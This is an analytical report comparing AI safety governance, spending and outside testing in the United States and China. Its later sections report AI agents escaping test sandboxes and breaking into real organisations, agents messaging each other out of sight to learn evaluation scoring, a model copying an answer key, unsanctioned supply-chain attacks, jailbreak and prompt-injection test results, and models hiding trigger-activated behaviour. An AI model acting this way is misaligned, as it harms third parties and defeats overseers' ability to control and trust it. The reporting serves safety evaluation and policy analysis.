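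The United States limits its agencies mainly through older rules, such as the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, which citizens can invoke in court. A Biden administration framework of October 2024 set limits specific to AI. It forbade national security agencies to use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to remove people from decisions about nuclear weapons. The framework was executive policy, which a later president can change without Congress, and it protected few people outside the United States. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon arose because Anthropic tried to keep limits in its contract on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to make any lawful use of the company's AI.

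No agreement between the rivals restricts the use of AI for spying, sabotage or propaganda against each other. The incident channel is the closest thing to one. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides the incidents it might cover into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI, but a government that ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it. In the Shenzhen declaration, all three presidents agreed that respect for the immunity of state officials is "of paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The passage doesn't mention AI, but it would make it harder to hold officials to account abroad for misusing it.

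### How outsiders could check

Outsiders can check some promises more fully than others, depending largely on whether the promise concerns a product, a company's conduct or a government's conduct. The table compares the main promises.

| Promise | Whom it binds | Penalty | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework 3.0 (2026) | Nobody directly; it advises developers, providers and users | None | Whether binding standards adopt its tests |
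| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Providers of services to the public in China | Suspension of the service, among others | How the public product behaves |
| China's agent policy (May 2026) | Developers of agents | None reported | Whether a user can interrupt agents on the market |
| China's agent standard (draft) | Suppliers of agents, once in force | Ban on sale | The same, against a published text |
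| Chinese industry commitments (2024) | 17 companies | None | What the companies disclose |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies | None | Auditors' reports, if anyone publishes them |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Published frameworks, compared with conduct |
| Russian code of ethics (2021) | Signatories, for civilian uses | None | Very little |
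| Nuclear statement (2024) | The US and Chinese governments, politically | None | Almost nothing |
| Incident channel (2026) | The same two governments, once it exists | None | Whether warnings match incidents that become public |
| Military understanding (November 2026) | The same two governments, by Bessent's account | None | Nothing, without an agreed text |

Outsiders can test whether an open-weight model resists shutdown or helps with a cyberattack without needing the developer's permission. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards envisage outside bodies and researchers auditing open models, and let developers commission third-party assessments. An assessor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Closed models are harder to examine, as TC260 complains in its framework, and one way to address this is to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic has advocated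 this and committed to it, while China has proposed nothing similar. Neither method covers a model that a state builds or modifies in secret.

A future agreement to limit development would need checks on computing power. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the saved records matched. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were. No government has agreed to this, and it would require each rival to let the other's inspectors, or a trusted third party's, into its most valuable data centres. The method could reveal an undeclared training run but not the finished model's purpose.

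Promises about military decisions are the hardest to check. A command system in which a general decides may look the same from outside as one in which software decides and a general signs. Inspectors who got close enough to tell the difference would also learn how to defeat the system, so neither army would let them in. States can still compare procedures, hold joint exercises or explain their rules to each other, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests for AI incidents. These measures build some confidence between governments acting in good faith, but they offer no protection against a government that intends to break its promise.

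The incident channel could provide the earliest real evidence of good faith. If an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in one country and breaks into a computer in the other, the victim's engineers may find traces of it. Their government would then know whether the other country had warned it, and how quickly. A prompt warning about an embarrassing accident would be better evidence of good faith than a public statement. If no warning came, the other government might not know about the escape, or might have decided to hide it. It would be difficult to tell which unless companies there had a duty to report such incidents to their own government.

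## What is spent on safety: money, staff and research

No government or leading developer publishes full accounts of its spending on AI safety. Outsiders have to estimate the effort from institute budgets, donations, job advertisements and research papers, each of which covers only part of it. China is harder to assess than the United States or Britain, because its largest safety bodies also do other work and its companies seldom describe their safety tests. There is no public data on Russia's safety effort.

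### Public money

Britain's safety institute, UK AISI, has an annual budget of almost $90 million, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 article for Project Syndicate, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. They compare these budgets with the number of notable models each country's developers released in 2025, which Stanford's AI Index put at 59 for the United States and one for Britain. CAISI therefore has about $250,000 a year for each American model. The comparison is a little unfair because UK AISI spends much of its money testing American and Chinese models, but CAISI's budget would still look small by other measures.

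American research grants for AI safety are modest too. In November 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million to projects on the safety of learning systems, as part of a $20 million programme that a private foundation helped fund.

There is no comparable figure for China. Lee and Hedlin note that it has no central, specialised body like CAISI, and that the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning agency and the science ministry share the supervision of AI. Concordia AI, which publishes the yearly survey *State of AI Safety in China*, found in work that predates the 2026 edition that the state had made no major investment in safety research. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* reported that there were still no figures for the money reaching independent researchers.

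According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, China's largest safety institutions are all part of the government or backed by it, but none of them works mainly on safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trains models, and CAICT covers many other subjects. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest. It has a programme for safe and trustworthy AI and released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026, but it also builds the InternLM family of models. The Chinese state therefore funds safety research, but the institutes' public budgets don't separate it from work on making models more capable.

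### Donors and independent researchers

The largest visible sum in the West comes from donors rather than governments. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, and expects the total to pass $1 billion in 2027 if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and make their staff wealthy. The estimate is rough, but even its lower end is more than twice the combined budgets of UK AISI and CAISI.

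Chinese donors give almost nothing to independent safety groups, although Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China with a combined wealth of $2.2 trillion. Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the Communist Party's leadership. Another law of that year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public security authorities. In the following years, many Chinese nonprofits that had received 80–90% of their funds from abroad came to receive that share from domestic sources.

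ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese safety work is limited more by a lack of money than by a lack of concern. A graduate in San Francisco or London can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the state nor the leading companies care about yet, while a graduate in Beijing must choose between an underfunded doctorate and one of a handful of posts. This convincingly explains why there is little independent research, but it is a weaker defence of the government, which could fund the research itself and has chosen to restrict the foreign funders who would.

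These donations are also weak evidence of how much the rival programmes invest. American philanthropists pay for safety research partly because they think companies and the government neglect it. Without their money, the public effort in the United States looks much closer to China's.

### What CnAISDA is

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to describe CnAISDA, a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and, more surprisingly, an industrial development centre that sits under the industry ministry and had done little on AI. Tsinghua is the core, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there. The best-known people are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's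 only winner of the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

The association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government at home. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it does not test models. Other countries had formed a network of safety institutes without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), written just before the launch in Paris, described CnAISDA as a bid to be included in international discussions. In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

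It has almost no resources. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. A year later, ChinaTalk still described it as a network of people employed by other institutions. The lack of a Chinese-language website is consistent with the view of Singer and colleagues that the government supports it mostly in order to take part in international discussions.

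Comparing that zero with UK AISI's $90 million would be misleading. Like the institutes in Canada, France and India, CnAISDA was built out of existing bodies, and its members do evaluate models. CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory test for faults ranging from answers that harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. The member institutions haven't published what the tests cost or how many people run them, so China's actual spending is above zero, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

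### Research papers

Papers are easier to count than money, and China's output of AI safety papers has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models in the previous six months, and named 11 groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. Topics included making language models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". EconoTimes reports that Concordia AI counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

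Output therefore nearly quadrupled in two years, though the comparison is rough because the later figures each cover a single month and the earlier one is a six-month average. The number of AI papers of every kind was also rising, so safety's share may not have grown much. Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, and EconoTimes notes that the research groups are concentrated in universities. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which decide how China's strongest models are trained and released, contribute fewer papers.

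Comparisons with the United States depend on a wider count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to sort the research literature by subject and found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of all AI research in those years. About 40% had American authors and 12% had Chinese ones. This count can't be compared directly with Concordia AI's because it includes work on the reliability of ordinary machine learning, and it ends before most of the Chinese growth.

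The number of safety papers is also a poor measure of effort, because one paper may take a student a month and another may take a team a year and a great deal of computing power. A published method doesn't protect anyone until a developer uses it.

### Safety teams inside companies

American companies disclose more about their safety work than Chinese ones, but what is known about their spending reflects poorly on them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling superintelligent systems. The team broke up in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received the promised share. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told the magazine that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. The company then had well over 1,000 employees. Kokotajlo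 is a critic of the company, and his figures exclude people who test current products, but they are among the few head counts made public.

Chinese developers have mostly placed safety inside their general compliance departments, but in October 2026 Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, announced a separate department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Seed moved its existing "Responsible AI" team and some of its chatbot staff into the department, which is to write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests and protective systems, monitor risks, and guard against models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chinese media called Seed the first frontier laboratory in the country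 to set up such a department.

The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reported that the department was also advertising for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Ten is a small number for one of the world's largest technology companies, although transferred staff make the total larger. More importantly, Seed also promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of the teams building frontier models. OpenAI's record is a good reason to wait and see whether Seed keeps this promise.

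ByteDance's department is a novelty, which suggests that few signatories of China's 2024 industry commitments thought their promise of dedicated safety teams required an independent one. A team inside a compliance department can still do good work, but it may have less power to delay a release when its managers are mainly concerned with the regulator. Thirteen Chinese companies have since signed further commitments on the safety of agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

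Some developers test more than they disclose. Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, in the *South China Morning Post*, cited one unnamed person as saying that DeepSeek had run internal evaluations of frontier risks. Chow noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such results. One reason, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), is that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already a problem for them abroad.

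Chinese companies are also reticent about publishing risk frameworks, in which a developer names dangerous abilities and explains how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. In December 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates models, listed 12 companies that had published one, and none was Chinese. China's fullest example is the framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Other Chinese developers can copy it but are not obliged to.

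Z.ai has shown some caution in practice through its staged release of GLM-5.3, which Concordia AI reported in September 2026. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually so that it can find faults while few people have the model. The method is weaker with open weights, because Z.ai can't recall them once people have downloaded them in the last stage. But a delay of several weeks puts a company at a disadvantage in a competitive market, so it is better evidence of safety investment than a signature on a pledge.

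### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that grades companies. Its staff gather public evidence and send each company a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The results from the December 2025 edition are below, with scores on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

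| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.98 |

The three Chinese companies score badly, but so do xAI and Meta. Most of the gap in scores is between three Western developers and everyone else, so nationality is at best part of the explanation. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

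The usual objection to the index is that it rewards disclosure. Information sharing is one of the six areas, and the experts can give little credit in the others for work they haven't heard of. If Chow's source is right, DeepSeek did tests that would have earned it a better grade had it published them. In the July 2025 edition, in which Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek both got an F, the institute acknowledged that self-regulation and public disclosure are less a part of corporate culture in China, where companies face state regulation instead. Both companies rose to a D within five months, and their practices seem unlikely to have changed that much so quickly.

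The objection has limits. Disclosure itself has safety value, because other researchers can find mistakes in a published test. Secrecy also protects companies that did no tests, since a reader of the index can't tell them from companies that tested carefully and published nothing. The grades are a reasonable guide to how much evidence of safety a company has offered the public, but a weak guide to how much it spends on safety.

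### Whether content control counts

Much of what Chinese companies count as safety spending may go towards controlling what their models generate about politics. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America wrote in November 2026 that the government's pre-release review is mainly meant to check that models comply with China's content rules. A TC260 technical document of February 2024 indicates the labour involved. It calls for providers to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for blocking and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing a model's output.

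China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Sacks disputes the view that China protects only the Party. She cites an official report on frontier risks from September 2026, which covers attacks on power and transport systems as well as a catastrophic loss of control. She also cites strict rules on companion chatbots that might lead users to harm themselves. Both are right about different parts of the same system, which is why China's safety spending is so hard to classify.

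Americans do not agree on what counts as AI safety either. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) noted that some people in AI policy see catastrophic risk as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing software. American companies can also inflate the share of their work they report as safety by including all the training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions, which makes the chatbots somewhat safer and much easier to sell.

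Estimates of China's spending on safety depend heavily on what counts as safety. If only research on frontier safety counts, Concordia AI's figure of 57 papers in a month would make 684 in a year, and at $100,000 per paper for salaries and computing, the total is about $68 million. A broader definition also includes content control. China's internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025, and if each employs ten people on content at $50,000 per person a year, that adds $173 million. Both estimates are rough because the costs per paper and per service are assumptions, and they omit unpublished safety work inside companies.

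Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that China would invest a total of 600 to 700 billion yuan (roughly $90 billion) in AI infrastructure that year. Most of that money goes to chips and buildings, so the last row is based on the assumption that research spending is a tenth as large.

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety research | $68 million | $68 million |
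| Content control | Not counted | $173 million |
| Total | $68 million | $241 million |
| Share of $90 billion in AI investment | 0.08% | 0.27% |
| Share of $9 billion in AI research | 0.8% | 2.7% |

Counting content control as safety work makes the estimated safety share of research three and a half times as large. If each service had 48 content staff instead of ten, this broader share would reach 10% without any more people working on loss of control. Anyone who quotes a Chinese safety budget therefore needs to say what work the staff do.

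Some of the costs can't be separated even in principle. The same filter may block recipes for nerve gas and questions about the Tiananmen protests, and the same engineer may maintain the blocklists for both. Only the work on blocking nerve gas recipes is safety investment as defined here, while the political censorship belongs with the evidence on selective use.

### A tenth or a third

Scientists have proposed much larger shares. In an article in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. The co-authors included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two leading figures in CnAISDA, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, who has elsewhere suggested a tenth.

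On the public evidence, no country comes near either figure. China falls far short in the calculation above unless content control is both counted and much more expensive than assumed. For the United States, the upper estimate of Western donations and CAISI's budget total $615 million, a tenth of a research budget of about $6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, so the national total must be far larger than $6 billion. The largest unknown is American companies' own spending on safety, which could in theory close the gap, but Kokotajlo's head count suggests that at least one leading company fell far short.

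The error in both estimates is larger than any plausible difference between them, so the shortfall does not show that China invests less than the United States relative to its resources. In absolute terms the American and British effort is almost certainly bigger, mainly because of donors and a few companies that publish their work. Britain may come closest to a tenth if one counts only public money, since it has a large institute and a small AI industry. But foreign companies build most of the models that UK AISI tests, and the scientists most wanted to change those companies' research budgets.

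## Outside tests of safeguards and control

Testers can learn something about a company's safety work without seeing its accounts, by giving its models requests and tasks and recording what they do. Government bodies and private researchers have tested whether the safeguards on Chinese and American models stop users from getting harmful help, and whether the models stay within the limits their operators set. Chinese models have been worse at refusing harmful requests, but the most serious known breaches of operators' limits were by American models.

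### CAISI's tests of refusals

CAISI published its first large comparison in September 2025. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. To test safeguards, CAISI sent openly malicious requests together with a common "jailbreak", a prompt meant to make a model ignore its training to refuse. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of these requests, while the American models answered 8%. CAISI also tested agents by hiding an attacker's instructions in material they had to read. DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey, for example by sending phishing emails or passing on passwords.

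Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Remler adds in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The American group included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so CAISI wasn't simply comparing open models with closed ones. But these DeepSeek models are now more than a year old, and a jailbreak that works on one generation may fail on the next.

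The headline findings of CAISI's next two evaluations concerned capability. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises the April 2026 evaluation. Newer evidence on refusals comes from the July 2026 evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in which CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and four American models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus.

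| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with a clearly stated harmful purpose, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most, even with the most effective jailbreak |
| Exploit development | Ten long tasks with no stated harmful purpose | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology | Questions scored for compliance and detail, not accuracy | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones |
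| Hijacking of agents | 31 publicly known attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Five runs of an automated system that searches for new attacks | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones |

GLM-5.2 was therefore much better protected than DeepSeek's 2025 models, at least against people who openly say what they want. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Its protection was weakest for exploit development, or writing programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Security researchers also write exploits, to show that a flaw is real, so a model that always refused would be less useful to them. A developer can check who its customers are and limit this help to some of them, but not once anyone can download the model.

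In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. They gave no refusal rate, and they ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure capability. The assessment therefore does not show how much weaker Kimi K3's safeguards were than those of an American product.

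American safeguards can also be defeated. Testers could get round the protections of every system they tried, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which covers two years of tests up to December 2025, although safeguards were improving and varied between companies. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat even the best-defended systems. The American advantage is that misuse takes more skill and time, which is enough to stop many criminals but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

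### What Chinese testers found

CAICT has also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In November 2025 it published full results, summarised by AI Safety in China, for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When testers posing as non-experts asked for attack code, 32.7% of attempts produced code that worked, and 9.5% of outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

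CAICT tested no American models, so its results can't show whether Chinese models are worse. They also can't be compared with CAISI's 94%, because the two tests used different requests and scoring. Remler complains that CAICT publishes only cursory, anonymised results, so a customer can't tell which two models were high risk. The results are still valuable, because an institute under the industry ministry has little reason to make Chinese products look dangerous.

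CAICT's accompanying report ranks loss of control of AGI as a "medium-low" priority, because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term. It also notes that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests Chinese and foreign models together. Its first report, described in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, was on the third quarter of 2025. The report covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI built the platform because developers' own evaluations use different tests, which makes them hard to compare, and most outside evaluations are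 done only once, so they don't show a trend.

The platform's report on the first quarter of 2026, published in May, concluded that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 at the World AI Conference in July and announced in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. Risk can rise while safeguards improve if models' ability to do harm grows faster. Suppose a new model answers 10% of harmful requests, down from 20% for its predecessor, but its answers are three times as useful to an attacker. Expected harm is then 50% higher (0.1 × 3 = 0.3, compared with 0.2 × 1 = 0.2). Part of the rise in the indices may also come from changes to the tests in version 2.0. These headline findings cover frontier models in general and don't rank the two countries.

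Test results also go out of date quickly. In late 2025 researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published PACEbench, a set of attack tasks in fairly realistic computer networks. None of the seven frontier models they tested got past real cyber defences, and they concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. Within a year, models had broken into real companies without being asked to.

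### American models that reached real systems

Testers run dangerous evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where a model can try attacks without harming anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from one during a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its own incident report.

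Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 produced ran on 15 systems. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) adds Meta to the companies whose models escaped a test and hacked a real business.

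Google isn't on The Next Web's list, but METR had examined Google's most capable internal models earlier in the year, along with those of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. This conclusion is about what could have happened, not an actual incident at Google.

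UK AISI, a government body, also disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people then install). It has since made its test environment more secure.

The best-known Chinese case is milder. In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American research firm, reported that Kimi K3 had left a sandbox built with UK AISI's software. Frontier ran the test independently, using software that anyone can download (Insurance Journal, 2026), although some headlines suggested that UK AISI had run it. The firm was testing Kimi K3's defensive skills and had left internet access open by mistake. Kimi K3 found the test's answer key online and copied the solution instead of working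 it out, but it didn't break into anything.

Yaron Singer, who heads Frontier, argued that Kimi K3 was still the greater worry because anyone can run it as it is, whereas the American models were either unreleased or tested with their safeguards deliberately lowered. This is a fair point about misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't show that Kimi K3 is harder to control. Frontier itself expects any capable model with similar access to look for such leaks, and in July UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

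### Why a ranking of countries fails

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) was published the week after the Hugging Face attack became public. It said that Washington and Beijing had spent that week arguing about whose models other countries should use, and argued that what a model had done was more important news.

China does worse than the United States on refusals but has fewer known break-ins. The break-in count is the worse measure, because nobody knows how many dangerous tests each side ran. Suppose American companies had run 10,000 such tests with four break-ins, and Chinese companies had run 100 with none. At the American rate, 100 tests would produce only 0.04 break-ins on average, so the Chinese result would be very weak evidence of greater safety. American models are also more capable, and some of the incidents required skills that Chinese models may not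 have had yet.

Outsiders have also examined American companies more closely than Chinese ones. Remler notes that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a separate assessment from UK AISI, whose publications had until this year covered only American systems. Four American companies let METR examine their internal models, but no outside group has published a similar review of a Chinese developer. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agents broke into a company in China, the public might never hear of it. But disclosure in the United States was partly luck, because Hugging Face noticed the attack and made it public before OpenAI had traced it.

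The incidents are also evidence against treating safety spending or a good reputation as proof of control. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest grades in the December 2025 Safety Index, and they account for the best-documented break-ins. The next edition again found existential safety the weakest area across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber filters were off in these tests, so the figures don't describe the public product. But filters that screen users' requests do little to stop a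 model from starting an attack that nobody requested.

A company can therefore be good at stopping customers from misusing a model but bad at controlling the model itself. American companies have put a lot of work into refusals. Customers, journalists and regulators can see these, but containment inside a laboratory is less visible until it fails.

### What open weights change

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and this training becomes part of the weights. They can also screen requests and answers with separate programs and watch accounts for suspicious behaviour, but these protections run on the company's servers and don't come with downloaded weights. Someone who has the weights can also train the refusals away at little cost. CAISI measured only what users can get by asking, so it describes its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse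 them.

Filters outside the model can make a large difference when testers compare systems. Suppose two models have identical training and would each answer 40% of a set of harmful requests. One runs behind a filter that blocks nine in ten of those answers, so its users get answers to only 4% of the requests. The other can be downloaded without a filter, so its users get the full 40%. A tester would find a tenfold gap even though both developers had trained their models equally well.

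In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared American models as the public gets them, with filters, to Chinese models run on its own servers without added filters. This is the right way to judge how much help a criminal can get, but it is less suitable for judging how hard Z.ai tried to prevent misuse, because Z.ai may run filters on its own commercial service. A fairer test of effort would compare that service with OpenAI's, and the downloaded GLM-5.2 with a downloaded American model such as gpt-oss.

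Open release also makes mistakes permanent. A company that sells access to a model can quickly repair a weak safeguard and close the accounts of people who abused it, but Moonshot can't do either for copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, describes a shrinking gap between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and competes with open ones, but UK AISI gives much the same warning. It thinks defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's best cyber capabilities become available without the safeguards that closed models have.

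In return, outsiders can inspect the models. Other researchers can download the weights that CAISI tested and check its results. Customers of a closed model have no technical means of verifying even which model they are using. Openness is therefore a kind of safety measure, particularly for a country whose companies otherwise disclose little.

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to judge a model than the programme behind it, because the weights don't show what tests the developer ran. Outside tests of the model can also miss problems. Researchers have shown that a model can behave well until a particular trigger appears, and testers may never try that trigger.

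One possible compromise is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and users have less to unlock. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on this method for open-weight protein models, which biologists use in research. The method removed dangerous abilities effectively and did little damage to useful ones, but further training by a user might undo the protection. American open-weight models have the same problem.

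### Whether weak safeguards mean low investment

Remler draws the strongest conclusion from these tests, writing in *Red Lines* that Chinese developers "systematically underinvest in guardrails for cyber-relevant outputs". He writes from the standpoint of US national security. He used to work on AI policy at the State Department, the report is about threats to the United States, and in a Just Security essay he calls for Washington to "degrade China's AI developers". The report and the essay count as one source because he wrote both. His standpoint doesn't make him wrong, but his claim involves two inferences that need separate evidence, one from a weak safeguard to low spending on it by the company, and the other from the company to the state.

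His best evidence for the first step is a set of biology tests. On one benchmark of harmful questions, newer models from three Chinese developers had much lower refusal rates than the developers' earlier models.

| Developer | Earlier refusal rate | Later refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 98% | 6% |
| ByteDance | 96% | 7% |
| MiniMax | 34% | Less than 1% |

Remler attributes the falls in refusals to the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Refusals recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the problem, so he infers that developers add safeguards to match published scores instead of building safeguards in. He also reports that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions tests for biological risks.

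A lack of resources doesn't explain this pattern well. MiniMax is fairly small, but Tencent and ByteDance are among the richest companies in China. Their earlier models had refused almost everything, so both companies knew how to train a model to refuse. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet its GLM-5.2 had better safeguards than CAISI found in other Chinese open-weight models. Money may matter more for expensive work, such as companies attacking their own models on a large scale before release or continuously monitoring what agents do.

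Chinese companies' later start explains more of the difference. OpenAI had been training chatbots to refuse harmful requests for years before DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. Remler finds that R1 refused harmful cyber requests at less than half the rate of GPT-4o, which was eight months old when R1 came out. The improvement from DeepSeek's 2025 models to GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI's finding that misuse safeguards are getting better, are what we would expect if Chinese companies were catching up. But inexperience doesn't explain why a company's refusal rate would fall from 98% to 6%. It seems more likely that the company didn't check the rate, or checked it and released the model anyway.

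Releasing model weights openly gives companies a reason to spend less on safeguards. If users can remove a safeguard cheaply, the developer gets less protection for its money, particularly against skilled attackers. This makes low spending understandable, but the spending is still low. Open release also can't explain every case, since ByteDance keeps the weights of its main Doubao models private.

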